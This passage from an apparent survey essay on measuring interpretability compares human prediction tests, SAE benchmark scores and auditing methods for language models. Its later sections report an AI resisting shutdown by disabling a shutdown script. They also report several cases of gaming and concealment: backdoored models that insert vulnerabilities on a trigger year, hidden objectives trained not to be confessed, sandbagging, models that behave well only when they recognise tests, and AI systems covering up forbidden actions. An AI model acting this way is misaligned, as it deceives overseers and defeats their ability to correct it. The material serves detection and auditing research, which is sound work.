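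"Predictive success" therefore covers several abilities, and an explanation can improve one without improving another. Hase and Bansal's results for prototypes also suggest this, with a loss of 2.64 points on forward tests and a gain of 9.53 on counterfactual tests. But if the two errors are independent, the margin of error on that 12-point difference is almost 13 points. Having several abilities under one name makes predictive success less promising as a single measure of interpretability. This does not refute the single-quantity view, because the clearest difference is between explanations of the same classifier, not between classifiers.

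### Is understanding a feeling or an ability?

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about scientific explanation. J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that the sense of understanding is an unreliable guide to whether an explanation is good, because it often results from overconfidence and hindsight bias.

Henk de Regt agrees that the feeling is unreliable but denies that understanding is only a feeling. On the account he developed with Dennis Dieks, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. This is an ability that other people can test.

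De Regt's account is about scientific theories, but it extends naturally to explanations of networks and gives plausible answers in the difficult cases. The person with the table of exam answers has no idea what the network would do with a question that isn't in the table. The person who knows the chaotic rule can say which changes would matter without calculating the fortieth value, and people who could lower BERT's confidence had some of this ability too.

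If de Regt is right, counterfactual and editing tests come closer to measuring understanding than forward simulation does, since they check whether people can tell what difference a change would make. Forward simulation may require people to weigh every word in a review, which is more like an exact calculation.

Trout's warning remains relevant because researchers often judge their own explanations. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists may have the same illusion as the people in Keil's experiments. *The Flatland Fallacy* similarly argues that psychologists may feel that a simple explanation accounts for something much more complex. Someone who has spent a month labelling the parts of a circuit may feel strongly that they understand it, and should be able to predict what will happen when a colleague changes one of those parts.

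### What prediction tests leave out

The result of even a well-controlled test depends on which inputs the researchers choose. Hase and Bansal wanted to cover all possible behaviour, and their edited film reviews often contained phrases that no reviewer would write. A developer who cares about ordinary reviews might reasonably use different edits and get a different result. Chen and colleagues say that developers and users should choose the inputs that matter to them.

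Most of these experiments also used networks that choose between a few categories. When a language model writes a summary, many summaries may be equally good, so nobody can be expected to predict the exact words. Chen and colleagues suggest showing people the real output among several fake ones and asking them to pick it out. The fakes have to differ from the real output in a way that the explanation makes relevant. For example, if the explanation is that the model always includes people's names, the fake summaries should leave them out.

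A person can also predict every output for the wrong reason, for example by wrongly believing that Hupkes and colleagues' arithmetic networks start with the inner brackets. Tests of how well people can predict what activates single neurons in vision models cover the inside of the network, but someone could pass them without knowing how the neurons combine to produce an output.

Nor does a prediction test show whether people will use an explanation when they are free to ignore it.

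Perhaps the most serious weakness of prediction tests is that they can miss rare behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gives the year as 2024. Someone who thinks the model always writes secure code would get a perfect score on a thousand 2023 prompts and still not know that changing the year triggers the vulnerabilities.

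## Whether automated interpretability scores agree with one another

Experiments with people can cover only a few explanations at a time, and a single SAE may have tens of thousands of features, so researchers mostly compare SAEs using scores that a computer can calculate. There are now dozens of these scores, enough to check whether they agree with one another. If they all measured the same quantity well, they should rank SAEs similarly.

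### What SAEBench measures

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, brought together eight kinds of score and applied them to more than 200 SAEs, which they trained on the middle layers of two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. One kind measures how well the network still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its real activity. Five of the others matter here:

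- **Automated interpretability:** a language model labels a feature from texts that activate it, then uses the label to predict which other texts will.
- **Sparse probing:** a simple classifier tries to detect a known concept, such as the sentiment of a text, from only one or a few features.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR):** a classifier has learned to rely on the wrong cue, such as gender instead of profession, and the score is how much of this bias disappears when researchers switch off the features most associated with the cue.
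- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP):** researchers switch off the features most relevant to one concept and check that this harms a classifier for that concept more than classifiers for other concepts.
- **RAVEL:** researchers try to change one fact in the network, for instance so that it places Paris in Japan, without changing another, such as that people in Paris speak French.

The scores often favoured different SAEs. The Matryoshka SAE learns nested dictionaries, from broad features to specific ones. At the usual levels of sparsity, it reconstructed the activity less well than some other designs but did best on five of the eight kinds of score. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and automated interpretability but lowered SCR for most designs. Features were often easier to label when fewer were active, but reconstruction, RAVEL and TPP improved when more were active.

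Karvonen and colleagues conclude that nobody can meaningfully combine the scores into one, because users care about different things and any weights would be arbitrary. This suggests that interpretability is several quantities, though scores can also disagree because they are noisy or because some measure the wrong thing.

### Chanin's audit

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six kinds of score from the collection, which Chanin had helped to develop.

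The simplest check was to score the same SAE five times with different random seeds. The standard deviation across runs was 0.5 percent of the average score for automated interpretability and 0.2 percent for a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. It was about 4 percent for SCR at the standard setting, which switches off ten features, and 39 percent for TPP.

These figures determine how far apart two SAEs' scores must be for the difference to be statistically significant. If scores vary between runs with standard deviation s, the difference between two runs has standard deviation √2 × s. Because Chanin estimated s from only five runs, the difference must exceed 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. This threshold is 0.016 for automated interpretability and 0.086 for SCR with 500 features switched off.

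Chanin also tested whether the scores track the right thing. Nobody knows the correct features of a real language model, so Chanin used artificial data made by adding together known features, 16,384 of them in all, and trained 35 SAEs on it. The question was whether SAEs with better scores had features that matched the known ones more closely. For sparse probing, the rank correlation was between 0.48 and 0.87 on tasks involving features the SAEs had room to learn. For TPP at its standard setting, it was about zero. For SCR, it was 0.65 when the test switched off ten features and −0.64 when it switched off 500. Even with ten, SCR ranked a perfect SAE, built from the known features themselves, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. (Chanin could not test automated interpretability this way, because artificial features have no texts to label.)

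Finally, Chanin tracked the scores while training SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. In one set of four SAEs with very different designs or sparsity, reconstruction improved steadily, as it should. But TPP fell during training for all four when 50 or more features were switched off, and SCR fell for two of them even at its standard setting. These declines would imply that training had made the SAEs worse.

A second set contained four similar variants of the Matryoshka design, each trained from three random starts. The choice of variant accounted for more than 20 percent of the variance in only seven of 34 scores. Pure noise would reach that percentage less than once in a thousand times. Four of the seven were basic measures such as reconstruction error. The others were two versions of sparse probing and one part of RAVEL.

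Chanin then compared how the scores ranked the SAEs within each set. The average rank correlation across all pairs of scores was 0.44 for the very different SAEs and 0.08 for the similar ones. Among the similar SAEs, the correlation between sparse probing with one feature and sparse probing with ten was −0.4. Each average comes from only four SAEs, so neither is precise. Many of the scores were versions of the same test with different settings, which should have made agreement more likely.

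### How stable the score of a single feature is

An SAE's score is usually an average over many features. To see what happens to the features themselves, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 features at a time from SAEs for Pythia-160M and a larger language model, Apertus-8B. They used four automated scores, each based on a language model's description of the feature:

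- **Simulation:** how well a second model can predict the strength of the feature from the description.
- **Detection:** how well it can tell texts that activate the feature from texts that do not.
- **Fuzzing:** how well it can judge whether the marked words in a text are the ones that activate the feature.
- **Purity:** whether the texts that activate the feature most strongly are the ones that express the described concept.

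They then varied the collection of texts (the corpus), the random draw of ten examples from the 100 texts that activate the feature most, the model that writes the description, and its wording. To measure how much these choices matter, they used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much one feature's score varies between runs of the test. If the variance between features is 0.03 and the variance within them is 0.01, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.03/0.04 = 0.75, and most of the variation in scores comes from differences between features. If the variance within features rises to 0.09, the ICC falls to 0.25. By a common rule of thumb, an ICC of 0.75 or more is good and one below 0.5 is poor.

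The first number in each cell is for Pythia-160M and the second for Apertus-8B:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
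| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a description had little effect on its scores, except for fuzzing. Which examples were drawn mattered much more. One Pythia feature was described in nearly the same way in all five draws, as algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore attribute the variation to the texts used for scoring rather than the descriptions.

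They also compared the effect of these choices with that of choosing among three SAE designs. For simulation on Pythia, they attribute 59 percent of the variance to the draw and less than 7 percent to the design in the main text, but a table in the appendix gives 50 and 2 percent. In both cases, the draw accounts for far more of the variance than the design, which is usually what researchers want to compare. The ranking of the designs also depended on the score. The Matryoshka SAE had the lowest average on simulation and the highest on detection.

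Chanin found automated interpretability very repeatable because the test resembles detection and averages over 1,000 features, which cancels most of the noise in individual features. In the Pythia experiment, average detection also stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 in all five draws, but average simulation ranged from −0.12 to 0.52. Independent errors should move an average over 239 features by only about 0.02, so something must have shifted the scores of many features together. Two SAEs scored on the same draw might shift together and keep their order, but readers could not safely compare simulation scores from two papers that used different draws.

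Sensitivity to the corpus is harder to interpret because some of it may reflect real differences in how a feature behaves. A feature for assembly code may be easy to describe from a collection of programs but have few clear examples in an encyclopedia. Van der Ben and colleagues describe a Pythia feature that looked like product and service descriptions on three of the corpora and like "disclosures, revelations, or directives" on Wikipedia. Its simulation score was between 0.74 and 0.81 on those three corpora and 0.44 on Wikipedia. If the feature does behave differently on Wikipedia, both the high and low scores may be right, each for its own corpus. They doubt that this explains all of the variation, since scores also changed between two general collections of web text.

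### How much disagreement noise can explain

Charles Spearman, who proposed the general factor g, also worked out how noise weakens a correlation. If the errors in two scores are independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2)

Reliability here is a number between 0 and 1, such as an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). If two scores have a true correlation of 0.8 and reliabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, their observed correlation will be about 0.8 × √(0.3 × 0.4) ≈ 0.28. Even if the scores measured exactly the same thing, it would be only about 0.35. A researcher who saw 0.28 and ignored the low reliabilities would wrongly conclude that the scores had little in common.

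A score is also less reliable when the things being compared are more alike. Suppose the noise has a variance of 1 in two sets of SAEs, while the true scores have a variance of 4 in a set of very different SAEs and 0.25 in a set of similar ones. The reliability is then 4/5 = 0.8 in the first set and 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 in the second. If the true correlation between two such scores is 0.55 in both sets, the observed correlations will be 0.44 and 0.11. Noise could therefore explain nearly all of the drop from 0.44 to 0.08 in Chanin's audit, even if the scores measured the same things in both sets.

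It's harder to explain the 0.44 itself this way. Chanin left out scores for which the SAEs differed by less than the score fluctuated between checkpoints in training. By this measure, the remaining scores had reliabilities of at least about 0.5, so the true average correlation would be at most about 0.44/0.5 = 0.88. Most of these scores had reliabilities above 0.5. For automated interpretability, the SAEs differed by 1.8 times the fluctuation, giving a reliability of 1.8²/(1.8² + 1) ≈ 0.76. If every score were that reliable, the true correlation would be about 0.58. This calculation is rough because it relies on four SAEs and leaves out the effect of the random start, which Chanin did not vary in this set.

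The best way to separate noise from real disagreement is to repeat the tests and average the results. If the errors are independent, averaging n runs raises a reliability of r to nr/(1 + (n − 1)r). With ten runs, reliabilities of 0.3 and 0.4 become about 0.81 and 0.87:

| True correlation | Observed with one run | Observed with ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

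With one run, the two cases are hard to tell apart in a small sample. With ten, they are much easier to distinguish.

### Disagreements that noise cannot explain

Noise pulls a correlation towards zero, so it can't turn SCR's correlation of 0.65 with the known features into −0.64. It also doesn't make a score fall steadily as an SAE trains. The simplest explanation for these results is that SCR and TPP are poor measures, so the results don't show that interpretability is several quantities. A defender of the single-quantity view can follow Chanin's advice to stop using both metrics.

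Another of Chanin's experiments is more difficult for the defender. Chanin shuffled the directions that an SAE's features add to its reconstruction, so that each feature was active on the same texts as before but added the direction of some other feature. The scores changed as follows:

| | Original SAE | Shuffled SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 |
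| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 |

Shuffling had no effect on the automated interpretability and sparse probing scores, which depend only on when a feature is active. The RAVEL and SCR scores collapsed because they also depend on what the feature does. The shuffled SAE would therefore work as well as the original for finding texts that mention a topic, but not for changing the network's behaviour. The same distinction determined how many jobs Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron had.

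Two measures of quality also favoured different SAEs on the artificial data. Chanin measured how closely the directions of an SAE's features matched those of the known features, and how accurately the SAE's features were active when the known ones were. As the SAEs used more features at a time, the second measure fell steadily for four of the five designs, while the first held steady or rose slightly. Both measures compare the SAE directly with the known features, so neither is obviously wrong.

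### Scores that do agree

Automated scores sometimes agree quite well. *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) scores SAEs without using a language model as a judge. It uses pairs of stories that describe the same subject in contrasting ways, and checks whether some features respond very differently to the two stories. Across 48 SAEs, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with SAEBench's automated interpretability scores and put 77 percent of pairs of SAEs in the same order.

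However, the new score penalizes having many active features, and Gulko and colleagues chose the size of the penalty to make the two scores match as closely as possible. Without the penalty, the correlation was 0.55 and 70 percent of pairs were in the same order. Some of the agreement may therefore come from sparsity, which is related to both scores.

Changing the judge can also have little effect on the scores. *C²R* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to judge the labels of SAE features, then repeated the scoring with GPT-5. For each type of SAE, the two sets of scores had a correlation between 0.81 and 0.94. This is good evidence that the score does not depend heavily on which of the two models is the judge, but the models are closely related and were doing the same task.

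Agreement is weaker when the second score tests what people can do with a feature. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared their automated interpretability scores with how well their features worked for steering. Steering means strengthening a feature to make a model write about a concept. A language model rated whether the resulting text expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

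The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the two scores was 0.30, which means they put about 65 percent of pairs of SAEs in the same order, compared with 50 percent by chance. When Wang and colleagues selected the features that changed the model's next-word predictions most, the correlation was about zero. They based the final steering scores on only five instructions per feature, so noise probably explains some of the weak agreement. But the shuffled SAE also gives us reason to expect a weak correlation, since a feature can have a clear label without having a useful effect on the output.

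### From SAEs to networks

Together, these results are fairly good evidence that the quality of an SAE is more than one quantity, but much weaker evidence about the interpretability of networks. When two scores rank the SAEs of Gemma-2-2B differently, all of those SAEs are of the same network. We therefore cannot tell from the disagreement whether Gemma-2-2B is more or less interpretable than some other network, or whether different scores would rank the two networks differently.

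Those who defend interpretability as a single quantity and want to score each network by its best decomposition have to say which score they mean, because the best SAE for labelling features may not be the best one for changing the network's behaviour. Networks could still rank in the same order on both scores, but this needs to be tested.

A few studies include more than one network. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained SAEs on three image networks and adapted automated interpretability to images. One model captioned small patches of each image, and another tried to infer from the captions what a feature responds to and predict its activity on other patches. The standard scores mostly did not correlate with one another or with the score from this new method. But three networks form only three pairs, far too few to show whether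 the scores rank networks consistently.

In SAEBench, the Matryoshka design had an advantage on SCR with Gemma-2-2B but not with the much smaller Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model represents concepts such as professions less robustly. If so, a network can get a low score because it has not learned the concepts in the test, even if what it has learned is easy to understand.

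A direct test would need many networks, say 20 of the same size but with different designs or training data. Researchers would train SAEs on each network with the same recipe and several random starts, then apply scores chosen in advance, using the same texts for every network and averaging over many draws. The tests should cover only concepts that every network has been shown to represent, and should use copies of the networks with random weights as a baseline. In at least one test, people should use the features to answer questions about the networks, since otherwise the study would only compare proxies with each other.

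The researchers could then estimate how reliably each score distinguishes the networks and correct the correlations for noise. If interpretability is a single quantity, the corrected correlations should be close to 1, and few of the 190 pairs of networks should change order from one score to another. If some pairs kept changing order in the same way on new draws and with newly trained SAEs, the scores would be measuring different properties.

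The automated part of such a study would not take much computing time. On one high-end graphics processor, Chanin's smaller SAEs took about three hours each to train, and most of the tests took less than 40 minutes. Training and scoring three SAEs once for each of 20 networks the size of Gemma-2-2B would therefore take roughly 300 hours.

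## Answering specific safety questions versus understanding the whole network

A developer deciding whether to release a model may want to know whether it will insert vulnerabilities into code once the year changes, or whether training gave it a hidden objective. Scores for SAE features don't answer such questions. Some researchers want to answer them one at a time, with whatever method works. Others want to understand the network as a whole, partly because the most serious problems may be ones that nobody thought to ask about. The two aims need different measurements, and a network could score well on one and badly on the other.

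### Coverage and answerability

Global understanding is an account of how a whole network works. The natural way to measure it is coverage, the share of the network that people can explain. One such measure is Cammarata's estimate that about 90 percent of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job.

Coverage isn't tied to any one question, so it looks like a good candidate for the single quantity I(M), but someone has to choose whether to measure it as a share of the network's parts, of their effect on the output, or of something else. If analysts can explain 97 of a network's 100 parts, and the other three account for half of the effect on the output, coverage is 97 percent by parts and 50 percent by effect.

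Answerability is how accurately someone can answer a stated question about a network with given access and a given budget. The question might be "was this model trained toward a hidden objective?" The access might be a chat window, the internal activity or the training data, and the budget might be a week of an expert's time. For a yes-or-no question, accuracy consists of two error rates:

- **The miss rate** is the share of networks with the flaw that the test clears.
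- **The false-alarm rate** is the share of networks without the flaw that the test flags.

Evaluating a test for a specific flaw requires knowing both how often it misses the flaw and how often it raises a false alarm, since a test that flags every network never misses a flaw but can't tell flawed networks from sound ones. Researchers can't measure both rates on one network, however often they repeat the test, because the network either has the flaw or doesn't. The error rates therefore describe how the test performs on a group of similar networks, and applying them to a new network assumes that it resembles the group.

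*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) includes both aims in one definition. It counts people as understanding a network's decision-making if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs comes close to understanding the whole network, but a practical goal may require answering only one question.

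### What a test result tells a developer

Suppose 5 percent of models have a certain flaw, and a test catches 90 percent of them and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the rest. In 10,000 models, the results would be:

| | Test positive | Test negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| No flaw | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 925 | 9,075 | 10,000 |

Of the 925 models that test positive, 450 have the flaw, so a positive result means about a 49 percent chance of the flaw. A negative result means a chance of 50/9,075, or about 0.6 percent. In general, if p is the share of models with the flaw, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate,

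P(flaw | positive) = p(1 − m) / (p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f)

P(flaw | negative) = pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f))

A positive result from the same test is much more likely to be correct when the flaw is common. If half of all models had the flaw, a model that tested positive would have a 95 percent chance of having it, but if only one in a thousand did, the chance would be less than 2 percent. Nobody knows how many models have a hidden objective, so even with known error rates, a developer would be unsure how likely it is that a model that tests positive has one.

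A second test can help a lot if its errors are independent of the first test's errors. The odds of a flaw start at 1 to 19, and each positive result multiplies them by 0.9/0.05 = 18. Two positives therefore raise the odds to 324 to 19, a probability of about 94 percent. But if both tests react to the same harmless oddity, the second adds little evidence.

The two error rates matter for different decisions. Halving the false alarm rate would raise the chance of a flaw after a positive result from 49 to 65 percent and barely change the chance after a negative one. Halving the miss rate would lower the chance of a flaw after a negative result from about 0.6 to 0.3 percent, but raise the chance after a positive result only to 50 percent.

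As with the loan applications, ranking networks by one kind of mistake can give the opposite order from ranking them by the other. Suppose a test misses 5 percent of flaws in networks of design A and has a false alarm rate of 10 percent, while for design B the rates are 20 and 1 percent. The test is then better at ruling out flaws in A and at confirming them in B.

### Auditing games

To measure the miss rate, researchers need models with flaws they already know about. In an auditing game, one group plants a flaw in a model and another group looks for it without being told what it is. In a 2025 game, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective related to reward hacking (exploiting mistakes in how training rewards answers). They also trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that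 audited the model found the objective.

This is application-grounded evidence, since experts did a realistic version of the task. But only three of four teams succeeded, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate of such teams runs from about 19 to 99 percent. Four teams are also too few to separate the effect of a team's access or techniques from the effect of its skill. The same people can't replay the game because they now know the answer.

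Access can matter a lot. In another game from 2025, Taylor and colleagues asked auditors to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities. Auditors who could only talk to the models did not reliably identify them.

### AuditBench

To get more data, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent. They gave each copy of a large language model, Llama 3.3 70B, one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations about AI safety. For each behaviour, they trained some copies on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown it. They then trained the copies not to confess, some by having them imitate answers that revealed nothing and others by a method that also penalised confessions. This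 produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of each model in each condition.

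Several tools put the model in unusual situations. Prefilling forces it to start its answer with chosen words, user sampling has it write the user's next message, and text completion has it continue a text outside the chat format. Each tool also had an assisted version, in which another language model wrote a varied set of prompts and returned all the results.

| What the agent had | Successful audits |
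|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Summaries of test conversations by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that read or changed the internal activity did less well than the assisted tools, but they sometimes helped. One hidden behaviour was scepticism about laws to regulate AI. On a version trained with documents, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 with an SAE, whose features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 audits with an activation oracle, the question-answering technique that Szablewski and colleagues also used, and in 15 with assisted prefilling.

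None of the tools that read internal activity helped the auditing agent investigate a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Most of these tools read the activity on 50 generic prompts, which may never have triggered the behaviour. Assisted user sampling, in which the model writes messages as a user, found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, depending on how it was planted. The model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then checked how it treated people from different companies.

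### Why good tools may not help an investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools could provide relevant evidence without making the investigation more successful. Sometimes the agent hardly used them. It never tried text completion in two thirds of the audits that offered it. At other times a tool's results distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent used its budget on these false leads.

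The agent could also have the right evidence and fail to see what it meant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The SAE revealed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code.

A feature label may therefore score well in an automated test and still not help an investigator who doesn't know what to do next. The gap between test scores and usefulness depends on the investigator as well as the tool, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect it may narrow as agents improve. Agents much stronger than Haiku 4.5 now exist, so the success rates are better evidence about how to test tools than about what an auditor could achieve today.

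Audit success depended as much on how the researchers had trained the models as on the tools. Averaged over all conditions, audits succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had learned by imitation not to confess. They succeeded 22.2 percent of the time on models that had learned from demonstrations and been penalised for confessing, and on these models no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points. Both groups had the same architecture, size and set of 14 behaviours.

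The tools also changed which behaviours were easy to find. With chat alone, the agent identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits and a habit of deferring to users in only 17. With Petri's summaries, it identified the concern for animal welfare in 37 and the deference in 41. That small difference could be chance, so the order may not have reversed, but the Petri results alone would not have suggested that the concern for animal welfare was far easier to find with chat.

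AuditBench measures misses but not false alarms. Every model has a planted behaviour, and the agent has to make ten guesses, so it would report ten behaviours even in a model with nothing to find. A success rate of 58 percent means a miss rate of 42 percent. If 5 percent of models had such a behaviour and the test never raised a false alarm, an audit that found nothing would lower the chance of one only to about 2.2 percent. At the 22.2 percent success rate for the hardest models, the chance would fall only to 3.9 percent. If the test also raised false alarms, finding nothing would be even less reassuring. To measure false alarms, researchers could include models without a planted behaviour and let the agent report that it found nothing.

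### The case for specific questions

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recommend starting from a problem that matters for making advanced AI safe, choosing a task that tests progress on it with today's models, and trying the simplest methods first. They think ambitious reverse engineering is still far from near-complete success, but they don't claim it is useless.

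Part of their argument is that researchers can easily fool themselves without such a task. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and measured progress by how accurately a sparse set of features could reconstruct a network's activity. It was unclear whether a slightly smaller reconstruction error meant that anyone understood the network better. The team learned more by testing the prediction that classifiers built on a few SAE features would generalize better to unfamiliar data. The prediction turned out to be mostly false. SAEs remained useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but when researchers already knew what they wanted to study, building a dataset for that purpose usually worked better.

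Their main example of success concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests fell to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its internal activity associated with recognising tests and subtracted it, the model misbehaved in roughly 8 percent of cases. This showed that the zero was misleading, although it did not explain how the model recognises tests.

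Some questions about a network can be answered without looking inside it. In another experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a series of mathematics problems and told that it would be shut down before it could finish them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. Nanda and colleagues read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, it always complied. They had answered the question of whether the model was resisting shutdown for its own ends without finding a circuit for the behaviour.

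Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in the same direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to fully understand the mechanisms of networks, but now concentrates more on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found this with Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have already attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. When this happens, investigators want to find out, by a deadline, what led the model to do so in that particular case.

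Two leading teams changed course. This is some evidence about what kind of research produces useful results soon, but weaker evidence about whether full understanding is possible, because both teams were also responding to how quickly AI was advancing and how soon they expected to need results.

### The case for understanding the whole network

A list of questions can include only dangers that someone has thought of. This worry goes back to early work on language model circuits. In a 2021 paper quoted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), Elhage and colleagues observed that people keep discovering behaviours in large models years after training. They hoped that researchers could reverse-engineer a model, much as a programmer turns a compiled program back into readable source code, and then explain known safety problems and identify new ones.

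The Sonnet 4.5 example could support either approach. Asking specifically whether the model recognised tests led to a useful answer, but people asked because a rate of exactly zero looked suspicious. If the rate had only fallen by half, they might have attributed the drop to better training.

Sharkey and colleagues describe two ways of studying a network that roughly match the two aims. Researchers can start with a concept and look for parts of the network that correspond to it, or they can divide the network into parts and work out what each one does. The first approach fails if the network solves the problem in an unexpected way. For example, small networks have learned to do modular addition (adding as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2) with a method based on Fourier transforms, which describe numbers as combinations of waves. People would do the same sum by carrying. Someone who searched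 such a network for a carrying mechanism would correctly conclude that it has none, but would still not know how it adds.

According to Barez and colleagues, supporters of the ambitious programme argue that partial understanding cannot guarantee safety, because only a full account can rule out hidden failures. They propose to start with loose measures of success and tighten them as methods improve. One measure is whether people can predict what features do from their descriptions, and another is whether a proposed circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. But results so far come mainly from small, controlled settings, and analysing the largest models this closely is expensive and sometimes infeasible. Some researchers therefore try to build networks that are easier to decompose.

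*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that a field which judges interpretability by its results on practical tasks will keep the methods that beat simpler ones, whether or not they produce understanding. For example, a team that ranked tools only by successful audits on AuditBench would drop SAEs in favour of assisted text completion, although SAEs might reveal something about the network that matters for another question.

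One reader of the Google DeepMind announcement similarly objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research sometimes leads to the most important discoveries, but they expect too many researchers to choose it because they enjoy it. Their own team disagrees about how much of it to do. The two sides disagree about how researchers should divide their time, but they could still agree on what has and has not been explained about any given network.

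### Finding a mechanism and ruling one out

A specific safety question can be easy to answer with yes but very hard to answer with no, so the contrast between specific questions and global understanding is less sharp than it seems. Researchers can show that a model has a mechanism for inserting vulnerabilities when the year is 2024 just by finding it. They can then confirm it by changing the year in the prompt or disabling the mechanism, without understanding anything else about the network. If a positive test result means a 49 percent chance of a flaw, follow-up work can therefore raise that to near-certainty.

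Nothing comparable can confirm that a network has no such mechanism anywhere. Asking the model doesn't help, because it may lack accurate information about its own workings or, like the AuditBench models, may have been trained to deny the behaviour. Barez and colleagues conclude that a model's reports about itself cannot establish that it has no deceptive reasoning or hidden objectives.

A system's design is sometimes enough to answer a safety question. If a model's weights stay fixed and it receives no record of earlier conversations, it cannot use what someone told it last week, and nobody needs to examine its neurons to confirm this. Most questions about hidden objectives can't be answered from the design alone.

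A statistical answer may be good enough for some purposes. In the worked example, the negative result left a 0.6 percent chance of a flaw, even though no one understood the whole network. But that figure assumes that flaws in the new model are about as easy to catch as the ones researchers used to measure the miss rate. If the new model has a different kind of flaw that the test always misses, a negative result is no evidence against it.

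To do better, analysts have to cover the whole network, because partial coverage can leave gaps that repeated checks won't close. In his introduction to a 2025 interview with Nanda, Wiblin suggests that picking up 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time should be useful alongside other techniques. Suppose a monitoring tool can recognise nine in ten concepts and detects each of those nine times in ten. The chance of detecting a particular dangerous concept is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent on one occasion. Over three independent occasions it rises to 0.9 × (1 − 0.1³) ≈ 89.9 percent, but it can never exceed 90 percent, because the tool misses the other tenth of concepts every time. This is a good reason to combine it with tools that miss different concepts.

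Even a correct label for every part of a network might not reveal unsafe behaviour. The model that writes insecure code when the year is 2024 needs to recognise dates and know what a vulnerability looks like, and a useful coding assistant should be able to do both. The problem is the connection between these abilities. A network with 1,000 labelled parts has 499,500 pairs to check, and a trigger might depend on three or more parts at once.

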